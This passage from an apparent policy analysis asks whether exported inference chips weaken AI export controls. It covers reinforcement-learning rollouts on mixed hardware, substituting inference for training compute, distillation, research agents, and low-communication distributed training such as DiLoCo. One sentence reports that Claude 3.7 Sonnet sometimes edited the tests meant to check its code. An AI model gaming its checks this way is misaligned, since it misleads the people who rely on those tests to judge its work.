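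The researchers then tested mixed systems that ran rollouts on H20s and the learner on H800s. These systems trained the same small models on mathematics 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as systems with the same budget but only one type of chip.

A hypothetical developer that does all of its reinforcement learning on 10,000 H100s would spend about 65 percent of the chips' time on rollouts, by the formula above. If it imported about 19,000 H20s to generate the rollouts, the H100s could spend all their time updating the model's weights, and the developer could do nearly three times as much reinforcement learning. The imported chips would do only inference. This assumes that rollouts and weights move between the two groups of chips without much delay, and that the methods still work at that scale.

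Chinese chips can also generate rollouts. Li and colleagues combined Huawei and Iluvatar chips with H800s in separate clusters and kept the learner on H800s throughout. The last two rows of the table divide each chip's speed by its hourly cost.

| | Iluvatar BI-V150 | Huawei A910X | Nvidia H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 96 trillion | 313 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.8 TB/s | 1.9 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
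| Cost per hour | $0.22 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| Trillion operations per second, per hourly dollar | 436 | 467 | 495 |
| Bandwidth in TB/s, per hourly dollar | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

A dollar buys roughly the same amount of arithmetic on all three chips, but about twice as much memory bandwidth on the Chinese ones. Of the mixtures the researchers tried with an 8-billion-parameter model, the one with only Chinese chips for rollouts generated the most tokens per dollar. Adding H800s made the system faster but more expensive. The researchers' scheduling method sent long rollouts to the H800s and short ones to the cheaper chips, which made generation up to 48 percent faster than the best alternative. So China can already supply some of its own rollout capacity, and its shortage of good learner chips is more severe. Imported inference chips would help China most when its domestic rollout capacity falls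 short of what its learners can use.

Other systems save money by using idle chips, which cloud companies sell at a discount and can take back at any moment. *Spotlight* (2026) puts the discount at 71.5 percent and notes that these chips are usually scattered over many servers with slow links between them. The slow links make these chips a poor choice for a learner but hardly matter for rollouts. In *RLBoost*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the learner on reserved H100s and moved part of the rollouts to discounted chips. When the cloud company took a chip back, another one continued the unfinished response. This setup made training 1.51 to 1.97 times as fast and provided 28 to 49 percent more training per dollar.

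For exports, the most relevant case is a data center already serving users. Operators buy enough chips for the busiest moments, so many are underused at other times. *ROSE* replayed a day of real traffic on eight H800s and found that the chips used 18.9 percent of their computing capacity on average. Its system keeps both a customer-facing model and a rollout model in each chip's memory. User requests always go first, and the rollout model runs only when there is enough slack. If traffic jumps, the system takes back memory used for rollouts and moves the rollouts to other chips.

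The researchers trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters and borrowed up to 64 serving chips. Training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on the dedicated chips alone, and responses to users stayed within their time limits. *ModelLess* (2026) instead hands over whole chips, because a second model in memory leaves less room for users' conversations. The chips then take some seconds to switch back.

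In June 2025, before these systems appeared, Patel and Kourabi wrote that at least one AI lab was doing something similar by generating training data on underused inference clusters, which made the extra computing effectively free. A foreign data center could do the same and still serve every customer it was built for.

These experiments are much smaller than frontier training runs. Most used models of at most 32 billion parameters and no more than about a hundred chips, although He and colleagues ran their system on more than a thousand. The advantage of cheap, high-bandwidth chips may also shrink as developers train models to work as agents. An agent processes a lot of input text, such as web pages and error messages, between its own short outputs. In the *ROSE* tests, input text made up 77 to 86 percent of all tokens. The H20 processes input slowly, so it should do worse on these rollouts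 than on long mathematical proofs.

### How much of frontier training is reinforcement learning

Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the evidence is limited. In mid-2025, Patel and Kourabi wrote that reinforcement learning generally used little computing compared with pretraining, at tens of thousands of chips.

Reinforcement learning has grown since. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, the company's gains came from reinforcement learning and other post-training. This shows that reinforcement learning can drive progress at the frontier, but not what share of computing it uses. SemiAnalysis added that OpenAI had since fixed its problems with pretraining, so pretraining may grow again too.

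The most direct comparison comes from the coding company Cursor, which disclosed that its model Composer 1.5 used more computing in reinforcement learning than in pretraining its base model, according to Digital Applied's marketing blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). The post concludes that the same is now true at frontier labs, but one coding model is weak evidence for that. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that complete post-training at the frontier was quickly moving out of reach for groups with limited resources, much as pretraining had by early 2023. That fits a large increase in cost, but again there is no number.

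How much of the work could move to inference hardware depends heavily on how much arithmetic reinforcement learning takes relative to pretraining. Assuming that pretraining uses chips as efficiently as the learner does, and that the learner uses every rollout, rollouts account for about 12 percent of the total chip time for training a model if reinforcement learning takes a tenth as much arithmetic as pretraining, and about 44 percent if it takes the same amount. In mid-2025 the lower figure was probably closer for most frontier models. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the share is moving toward the higher figure, though nobody outside the companies can say how far it has moved.

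Epoch AI, a research organization, found that final training runs were a small share of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other development work. Reinforcement learning experiments also need rollouts, and many of these experiments are small enough to run at a modest inference site.

### What inference hardware cannot supply

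Reinforcement learning still needs a learner, which must run on chips with fast links to one another. By the estimates above, the learner takes 35 percent of the chip time if it uses every rollout and 21 percent if it uses half. A country with plenty of inference chips but no good learner would still be slow at reinforcement learning. But it would need far fewer learner chips than if it ran the whole process on them, so controls on the best chips are somewhat less effective when inference chips are plentiful.

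The loop also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a weak model fails every attempt at a problem, every advantage is zero and the learner has nothing to reinforce. Developers can choose easier problems, but in practice they start from a strong pretrained model. An exporter that did its pretraining only at home would control access to such models if nobody released good ones for download.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how the company downloaded Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and applied its own reinforcement learning to it. The table compares the result with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on four coding tests, the first of which Cognition designed.

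| Test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% |

SWE-2 came close to GPT-6 Astra or beat it on three of the tests. On Terminal-Bench 4, it improved by about as many points but stayed far behind. Reinforcement learning on another developer's model can bring a company near the frontier in some skills while leaving a wide gap in others. Kimi K3 had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning for coding, so the gains of 4.5 to 5.8 points show that further training of this kind could still improve the model.

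Besides chips and a good base model, reinforcement learning needs tasks and graders, and Patel and Kourabi describe how much engineering goes into them. Models exploit flaws in carelessly designed ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sometimes edited the tests that were supposed to check its code. Long tasks are even harder, because the model may work for hours and get a single score at the end.

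One reason to expect diminishing returns from reinforcement learning is that it gives the model much less information per token than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token, whereas a mathematics rollout of 8,500 tokens may produce only one bit of information, which is whether the answer was right. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts the shift to reinforcement learning with the earlier era, in which OpenAI increased pretraining compute a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. A similar expansion of reinforcement learning would be difficult. While reinforcement learning uses a hundredth as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9 percent to the total used to train a model. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by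 5.5.

In a reply to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI agrees that if a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, improving its results that way often takes less compute than more reinforcement learning. But Epoch considers the data on how reinforcement learning scales too limited for firm conclusions, and thinks the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It also points out that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it previously could not do with any amount of thinking time.

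Even if reinforcement learning is as inefficient as pessimists claim, that does not clearly help the exporter. A method that learns little from each rollout needs more rollouts for the same gain, so developers who still think the gain is worth the cost will want more inference chips.

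## Inference as a source of capability

Inference chips can add to a country's AI capability even without a learner. Their operator can run a model longer on each question, use a strong model to write training text for another, or use AI agents to do AI research. If these methods add a lot of capability, the hedge's second premise is false even where nobody does reinforcement learning.

### Thinking longer and trying again

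A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A longer chain gives it room to split a problem into parts and backtrack from mistakes. The operator can also run the model on the same question many times and choose among the answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls longer reasoning "sequential" scaling and repeated attempts "parallel" scaling.

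Repeated attempts help because a model that usually fails may still succeed now and then. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts include at least one solution is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5 percent, 14 attempts give a 51 percent chance of at least one correct answer, and 45 attempts give 90 percent. The operator still has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. If the answer is a computer program, the operator can test it. If no such test exists, the operator can take the most common answer or use another model to judge the answers, but either method may select a common wrong answer over a rare correct one.

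*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how scores rise with the number of tokens. For the paper, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could submit as many answers as they liked, and they summarized their earlier work when it no longer fit in the context window. The table gives the average gain from raising the token budget above the usual level.

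| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
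| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on them by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, by contrast, using 600 times as many tokens had almost no effect. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, as in code and mathematics.

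The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. A problem counted as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points with feedback after each submission on whether it was correct, and 8.3 points without it, so an operator without a reliable way to check answers would gain less.

Performance usually improves with the logarithm of inference compute. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's charts for o1, where 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20 percent to about 80. Ord estimates that the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning,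 but the estimate relies on the slopes of a few published charts.

Some of the rise reflects bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to what a human would cost. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person takes to do the task: thousands for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. An agent that uses 30 million tokens on a 20-hour job may be no less efficient than one that uses a million on a short job. For such tasks, imported inference chips mainly let the importer do more work, rather than giving it a smarter model.

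### How much training it replaces

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by training compute and counted the tokens they used on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations scored 70 percent using 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million to reach the same score. By these counts, 14 times as many tokens made up for a tenfold difference in training compute, though Ruiloba Portilla gives the rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. Both figures fit a 2023 Epoch AI estimate that cutting training compute tenfold requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

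When inference substitutes for training, the number of operations increases less than the number of tokens, because a model with less training is usually smaller and needs fewer operations per token. If developers increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times the parameters. Generating 14 to 25 times as many tokens with the smaller model then requires only about 4.5 to 8 times as many operations.

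Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says that inference compute can substitute for training compute only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every period studied, although newer models generally benefited from more tokens before that happened. How well the substitution works also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from each tenfold increase in tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In general, the larger model gained more than the smaller one from extra tokens on the harder benchmarks, so inference seems to be a poorer substitute for training on the problems where frontier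 models matter most.

Whether it is worth training a smaller model and using more compute per answer depends on how many questions the owner wants to answer. Suppose one developer uses 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters, and another uses 10²⁶ to train one with 316 billion. The larger model answers a question in 1,000 tokens, and the smaller one needs 14,400 to do as well. The smaller model then uses about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ more operations per answer, but its training took 9 × 10²⁵ fewer. The extra inference cancels that saving after 40 billion answers, or about 10 billion if chips are a quarter as efficient at generating text as at training. A service handling billions of queries a day, the scale Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe, would reach the break-even point within days. A weapons laboratory or a chip designer with a million hard questions would stay far below it.

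This suits the owner of H20s, which train slowly but generate text well. A training run of 10²⁵ operations on 100,000 H20s takes about 22 days, compared with 220 days for the run of 10²⁶ considered earlier. The owner can train the smaller model and make up part of the difference in capability by using more computation when running it.

### Text that one model writes for another

The capability a model gains from extra computation at run time lasts only for that run, but a developer can save the outputs and train on them. This is called distillation when a strong "teacher" model writes the outputs and a "student" model, usually smaller, learns from them.

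Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, describe a typical pipeline. They gave a teacher model questions with known answers in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. Their software compared each response with the known answer, discarded wrong responses and had the teacher try again. One teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, produced 283,335 correct solutions with their reasoning. The researchers then trained student models with 0.8 to 20 billion parameters on these solutions.

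Generating the solutions with the teacher took about 348 hours of H100 time. Training a student with 9 billion parameters on the full solutions took 26.7 hours, so generation accounted for 93 percent of the computing for that student. All 55 training runs together took 281 hours, and when all of them are counted, generation still accounted for 55 percent of the computing.

Including the reasoning in the training data was worth the extra compute. With a low-compute training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 86.2 percent after learning from full solutions and 78.1 percent after learning from the answers alone. Having other models shorten the solutions made training two to almost eight times as fast but reduced accuracy somewhat. Shortening is itself inference, so it shifts more of the work from training to inference.

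*Compress-Distill* started from pretrained students. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, used generated text for pretraining too. It turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, and trained models from scratch on that text alone. Generating the text took 10,804 H100-hours, about two-thirds of the total, not counting calls to Google's Gemini. Training took 4,936 H100-hours and fine-tuning another 195. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this text beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even after those models had received extra training in answering questions.

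For a frontier model the balance would be different, as a simple formula shows. With the usual 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to learn from it,

generation ÷ training = (k × T) ÷ (3 × S × e).

T and S are the numbers of parameters the teacher and student use per token, k is the number of tokens generated for each one kept, and e is the number of times the student reads the text. If the two models are the same size and every token is kept and read once, generation takes a third as many operations as training. If the student is instead a tenth of the teacher's size, generation takes 3.3 times as many operations as training. The formula understates the chip time generation takes. Griot and colleagues' teacher uses 17 billion parameters per token, which gives a ratio of 0.63 for the 9-billion-parameter student, but the measured ratio was 13. Generation's low efficiency probably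 explains much of the gap, and discarded answers and the overhead of running a very large model may explain the rest.

Generated training data is easier to produce abroad than reinforcement learning rollouts, because the teacher model's weights stay fixed, while the chips producing rollouts need new weights after every few updates. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) notes that a developer generates the text once and reuses it for student models of several sizes. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated more than a trillion tokens for a single study. A thousand H100s running Llama 3-70B at 10 percent of their rated speed could generate that much in about 16 days, and the result would take up only a few terabytes.

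A student model trained to copy a teacher model tends to approach the teacher's level but not pass it. To go further, a developer can give the teacher extra inference, train the student to produce the improved answers without the extra inference, and repeat with the student as the new teacher. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play Go. It called its neural network thousands of times per move to search ahead, then trained the network to predict the moves that the search chose. After 40 days and 29 million games, it had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, the final network was rated 3,055, so the network alone had learned to play at a professional level.

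Most work lacks the exact rules and clear winner that Go has. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no lab had been seen to use this cycle successfully for language models, and that it might stall early or work only in mathematics and programming. When models learn from other models' unchecked text, errors can also build up and output can become less varied. Ten months after Ord, Ruiloba Portilla found the conditions for the cycle in place, since inference was getting cheaper and developers were favoring small models that are cheap to run, but could not tell from public data whether any lab was using it.

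### Agents that do AI research

An AI agent can read code, propose a change, run an experiment and use the result to choose the next one. The agent uses inference to propose changes and write code. The experiments often involve training small models or timing software on chips, so they need other computing as well.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, tested how far such agents get with more tokens. They gave four commercial agents 14 open-ended problems, including machine-learning research and writing faster GPU kernels (the small programs that carry out a chip's calculations). Each agent worked on each problem in five separate sessions of up to 100 million tokens.

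To compare different problems, the researchers used the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They compared the agents with the simple alternative of starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. If one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, every attempt is equally likely to be the best of all, so the odds are n to m. Ten times as many attempts are therefore worth exactly 400 points. An agent that learns from its earlier work should do better than that.

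Several agents did so at first. All of them kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but at the largest budgets their gains had fallen below 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and starting a new session helped more than continuing the same one. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat a single long session by 264 points. In a programming contest, the agents' progress flattened within a day, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook them within days. More inference still improved these agents' results, but by diminishing amounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may keep improving for longer.

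Better scores on single tasks do not translate directly into faster research. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments. Agents that do the thinking and coding ten times as fast would make the whole project only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents would only double its speed. Epoch AI's figures on development spending suggest that experiments are a large part of frontier research. A country with many inference chips and few training chips could therefore generate far more ideas than it could test at scale.

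Kernel writing is an exception, because an agent can test a kernel quickly on a single chip. If better kernels made training 10 percent faster on a cluster of 100,000 chips, the gain would be equivalent to adding 10,000 chips. Inference on exported chips could therefore add to training capacity at home, even if none of those chips were used for training.

### What a count of training compute leaves out

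Laws usually identify powerful AI models by their training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". An American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, and California's AI safety law uses the same figure and a company revenue test. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU and US thresholds and a British code of practice and found that none of them attached an obligation to inference.

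Ansari and Ord both argue that this leaves a gap. Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ by reasoning longer or trying more often. In Ord's example, 10,000 times as much inference raises a model from 10²⁴ to the level of 10²⁷. At Ruiloba Portilla's rates, Ansari's example would take 200 to 600 times as many tokens and Ord's 3,000 to 16,000 times. But those rates come from a comparison across only a tenfold difference in training compute. Inference can often substitute for training over only a few orders of magnitude, so the substitution may not extend as far as Ord's example. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the amount of inference required and its diminishing returns slightly weaken Ord's worry, but that thresholds should still account for the capability that inference can add.

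The gap is somewhat narrower in Europe than Ansari's review suggests. Ord notes that inference used during training counts toward the EU threshold, and that under the AI Act's code of practice, developers should account for inference when they assess a model's risks. However, the threshold triggers oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market.

An export license that limited only training runs would leave a wider gap. Ten thousand H100s generating text at 10 percent of their rated speed perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations a year. The operator could use all of these operations to answer hard questions, generate training text or run research agents, without a training run to report. Ord also expects chip export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI as inference matters more, because more suppliers can provide inference.

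The best defense of the thresholds is that inference makes a good model more useful but does not replace one. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training scored higher at every level of inference. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets and solved harder tasks. An exporter that keeps the best models to itself therefore stays ahead of a buyer with the same amount of inference. This lead shrinks if the buyer has much more inference or can download a model close to the frontier. Ord would keep the thresholds, perhaps with a lower one for models built to reason at length, and have regulators test what models can do when given plenty of inference.

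Extra reasoning also costs the owner money on every question, but the price of a given level of performance is falling. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that it falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Reaching 27 percent on FrontierMath took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, when it cost about a third as much. Distillation is one cause of the decline, though Epoch warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

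Running a model, however long, does not change its weights, which defenders of the thresholds can also cite in their favor. An exporter that cuts off the chips therefore cuts off any capability that comes from reasoning at run time. The argument is weaker when the chips are used to generate training data, because the operator can copy a trillion tokens of checked solutions, send them to a training cluster anywhere, and keep using them after losing the chips.

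## Training across several data centers

If an exporter licenses several foreign inference data centers, each too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, their operator could try to train one model across all of them. Whether this works depends mainly on how much data the sites must exchange. Ordinary pretraining requires an enormous amount, though newer methods need far less. In reinforcement learning, the sites that generate rollouts need little more than regular copies of the latest weights.

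### Why ordinary training needs such fast links

In ordinary pretraining, groups of chips combine their corrections to the weights at every step. This keeps their copies of the model identical, and the result is almost the same as if one machine had processed all the text.

Suppose two sites share the run that trains Llama 3-70B on 10 trillion tokens in about twelve days. If each step covers 16 million tokens, an illustrative figure, the run has 625,000 steps of about 1.7 seconds each. At every step, each site has to send the other a correction for each of 70.4 billion weights, or 141 gigabytes at 16 bits per value. Sending that much data within each step requires a link of about 670 gigabits per second, and the link must be several times faster to keep the chips from spending much of their time waiting.

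Processing more text per step would reduce the number of exchanges, but Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains that beyond a "critical batch size", adding text to a step improves the model very little. Distance adds little delay, since light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber and a step takes a second or more. Some other ways of dividing a model, however, split the arithmetic within each layer, so the chips exchange data many times per step and have to stay close together.

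Ordinary training is far too slow to be practical over the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, in 2023. It lets each site train alone for a while before the sites combine their work. One round goes as follows:

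1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains for H steps in the ordinary way, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, and the sites average these differences.
4. The software uses the average to update the starting weights. Every site copies the result and begins the next round.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) writes the last two steps as

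Δ = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ),

where M is the number of sites, θ_old the starting weights, and θ_m the weights with which site m finished. OuterOpt, the "outer optimizer", turns the average difference into an update. The simplest version subtracts Δ from the starting weights. If a weight starts at 0.50 and four sites finish with 0.46, 0.47, 0.48 and 0.51, the average difference is 0.02 and the new weight is 0.48, the plain average of the four. DiLoCo also uses momentum, so a weight that keeps moving in the same direction over several rounds moves further. Its developers found that this gave much better models than plain averaging.

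The sites now exchange data once every H steps. If H is 100 in the Llama example, they have nearly three minutes for each exchange, and the average traffic falls from 670 gigabits per second to under 7. DiLoCo tested up to 500 local steps between exchanges and found only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI.

Quality falls because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and it falls further as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same pattern held with more sites, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run at one site to reach the same quality.

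DiLoCo originally sent each update all at once, so the sites still briefly needed a fast link, and the chips sat idle during the transfer. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while training continues. It also uses only 4 bits for each value it sends.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Streaming DiLoCo, all sites still move from round to round together, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. Google removed this constraint in April 2026 with Decoupled DiLoCo. Each site, or "island", trains at its own speed and sends fragments of its weights to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors. The program can update a fragment after receiving it from only one island, though it usually waits briefly for others. Islands that have processed more text since the last exchange have more influence on the update. An island that fails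 can rejoin later with current weights.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can often provide. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. In a simulation of eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

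Decoupled DiLoCo reduced model quality very little. Models trained with it averaged 64.1 percent on Google's benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training. In the technical paper, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens by eight islands scored 69.8 percent on text tasks and 58.8 percent on vision tasks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 percent for the conventionally trained version. These results look better than the 1.5-fold loss of compute that Epoch AI reported for eight sites, but the two may be compatible, because a moderate change in compute may move benchmark averages by only about a point.

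Two other experiments suggest that an operator could combine inference sites with different hardware and train on them when they are quiet. In one, Google simulated chips that were available only part of the time, as they might be when fewer customers are awake. The run used four islands throughout and up to twelve more during half of the computation. Adding all twelve cut training time by 38 percent with no loss of quality. The same addition cut conventional training time by only 20 percent, and smaller additions lengthened it because bringing chips in and out took too long. In the other experiment, eight islands with two generations of Google's TPU chips trained a model about as well as a system that waited for the slowest island at every exchange.

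All of this evidence comes from small models. The largest model in the paper's comparisons had 9 billion parameters, and no run used more than about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/3,000 of the 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example. The researchers say the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, but nobody has published a test at frontier scale.

### What the links have to carry

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, November 2026) examines how good a long-distance fiber link has to be for this kind of training. Telecommunications companies design such links to deliver every bit correctly 99.999 percent of the time. Reddy simulated four sites and a central hub exchanging updates over 1,000 kilometers of standard fiber, and degraded the link in various ways.

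Sending each value in 5 bits raised the model's final error by about 0.4 percent, roughly the margin of uncertainty, while 4 bits raised it by 1.8 percent. Training also tolerated a link that was down for 2 percent of the rounds. Cutting each value from 16 bits to 5 tripled the number of values that one wavelength of light could carry, from 52 billion a second to 158 billion. Designing the link to be only as reliable as training needs added another 6 percent. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from compression, which existing versions of DiLoCo already use, so an operator would gain little by building special links.

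One wavelength carrying 158 billion values a second would transmit an update for a trillion-parameter model in about six seconds, and a single pair of fibers can carry dozens of wavelengths. The table shows the link speed the model would need if each training step took five seconds.

| Method | Data each site sends | Time available | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, with a short pause | 2 TB | 0.2 seconds | 80 terabits per second |
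| DiLoCo, 100 local steps, 16 bits per value | 2 TB | 500 seconds | 32 gigabits per second |
| DiLoCo, 100 local steps, 5 bits per value | 625 GB | 500 seconds | 10 gigabits per second |

The requirement of 5 bits is tentative because Reddy measured it on a network with only 22,000 parameters. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated a single bit per value, but only in the early part of its training, when it is easiest to improve. The simulations also showed that the scaling factor shared by each block of 32 values has to arrive intact. In the language model, an error rate of one in a million in these factors ended the run, but ordinary error correction can protect them.

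### One company with several large sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes "distributed" training, which one organization coordinates across several distant sites, from "decentralised" training, which involves many contributors with nobody in charge. Policy debates often confuse the two. Both can use DiLoCo, but they differ greatly in number of chips and network capacity.

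Large companies have trained individual models across several sites for some time. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the sites are not public. Epoch AI says that Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

To find out how far training across sites could scale, Epoch planned a hypothetical run on chips drawing 10 gigawatts, more than any single US power plant can supply. It divided the chips among 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States and connected the sites with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The run would take about 100 days and use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Epoch used conventional training, in which the sites exchange data at every step, because it wanted to test the hardest case.

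Each step would take about 4.8 seconds. To lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent, the sites would have to finish each exchange in about a quarter of a second. The obstacle is the amount of data. Signals need only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, but each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Epoch estimates that on land the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers, excluding chips.

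A company with enough money does not need DiLoCo to train across several large sites in the same part of the world. Epoch still expects companies to prefer single campuses of up to several gigawatts, because connecting several sites requires more permits and engineering work, and gives the training run more ways to fail. A single campus can also run any future training method that needs more communication.

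In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even counting all their sites, and that large fiber projects are hard to hide. The ownership argument still holds, but the fiber argument became weaker when Google trained across four regions at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, since a run like that may need no new cables.

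### Many small sites on the public internet

Startups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis want to train large models on chips that many separate owners contribute. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. One of them, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train.

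*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., March 2026) describes a larger run. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and a separate program checked whether each contribution improved the model. At least 70 participants joined over the course of the run, but no more than 20 contributed to any one round.

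Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. The software then sent only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096, at 2 bits each, and kept the rest to add to later updates. This made the updates more than 146 times smaller. Exchanging them took 70 seconds, so the chips were training about 94 percent of the time. Each exchange had taken more than eight minutes for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size.

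Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained at one site on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 percent. LLaMA-2-70B did better on some other tests, including a common-sense test where it scored 84.3 percent to Covenant-72B's 80.6. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks old-fashioned in 2026.

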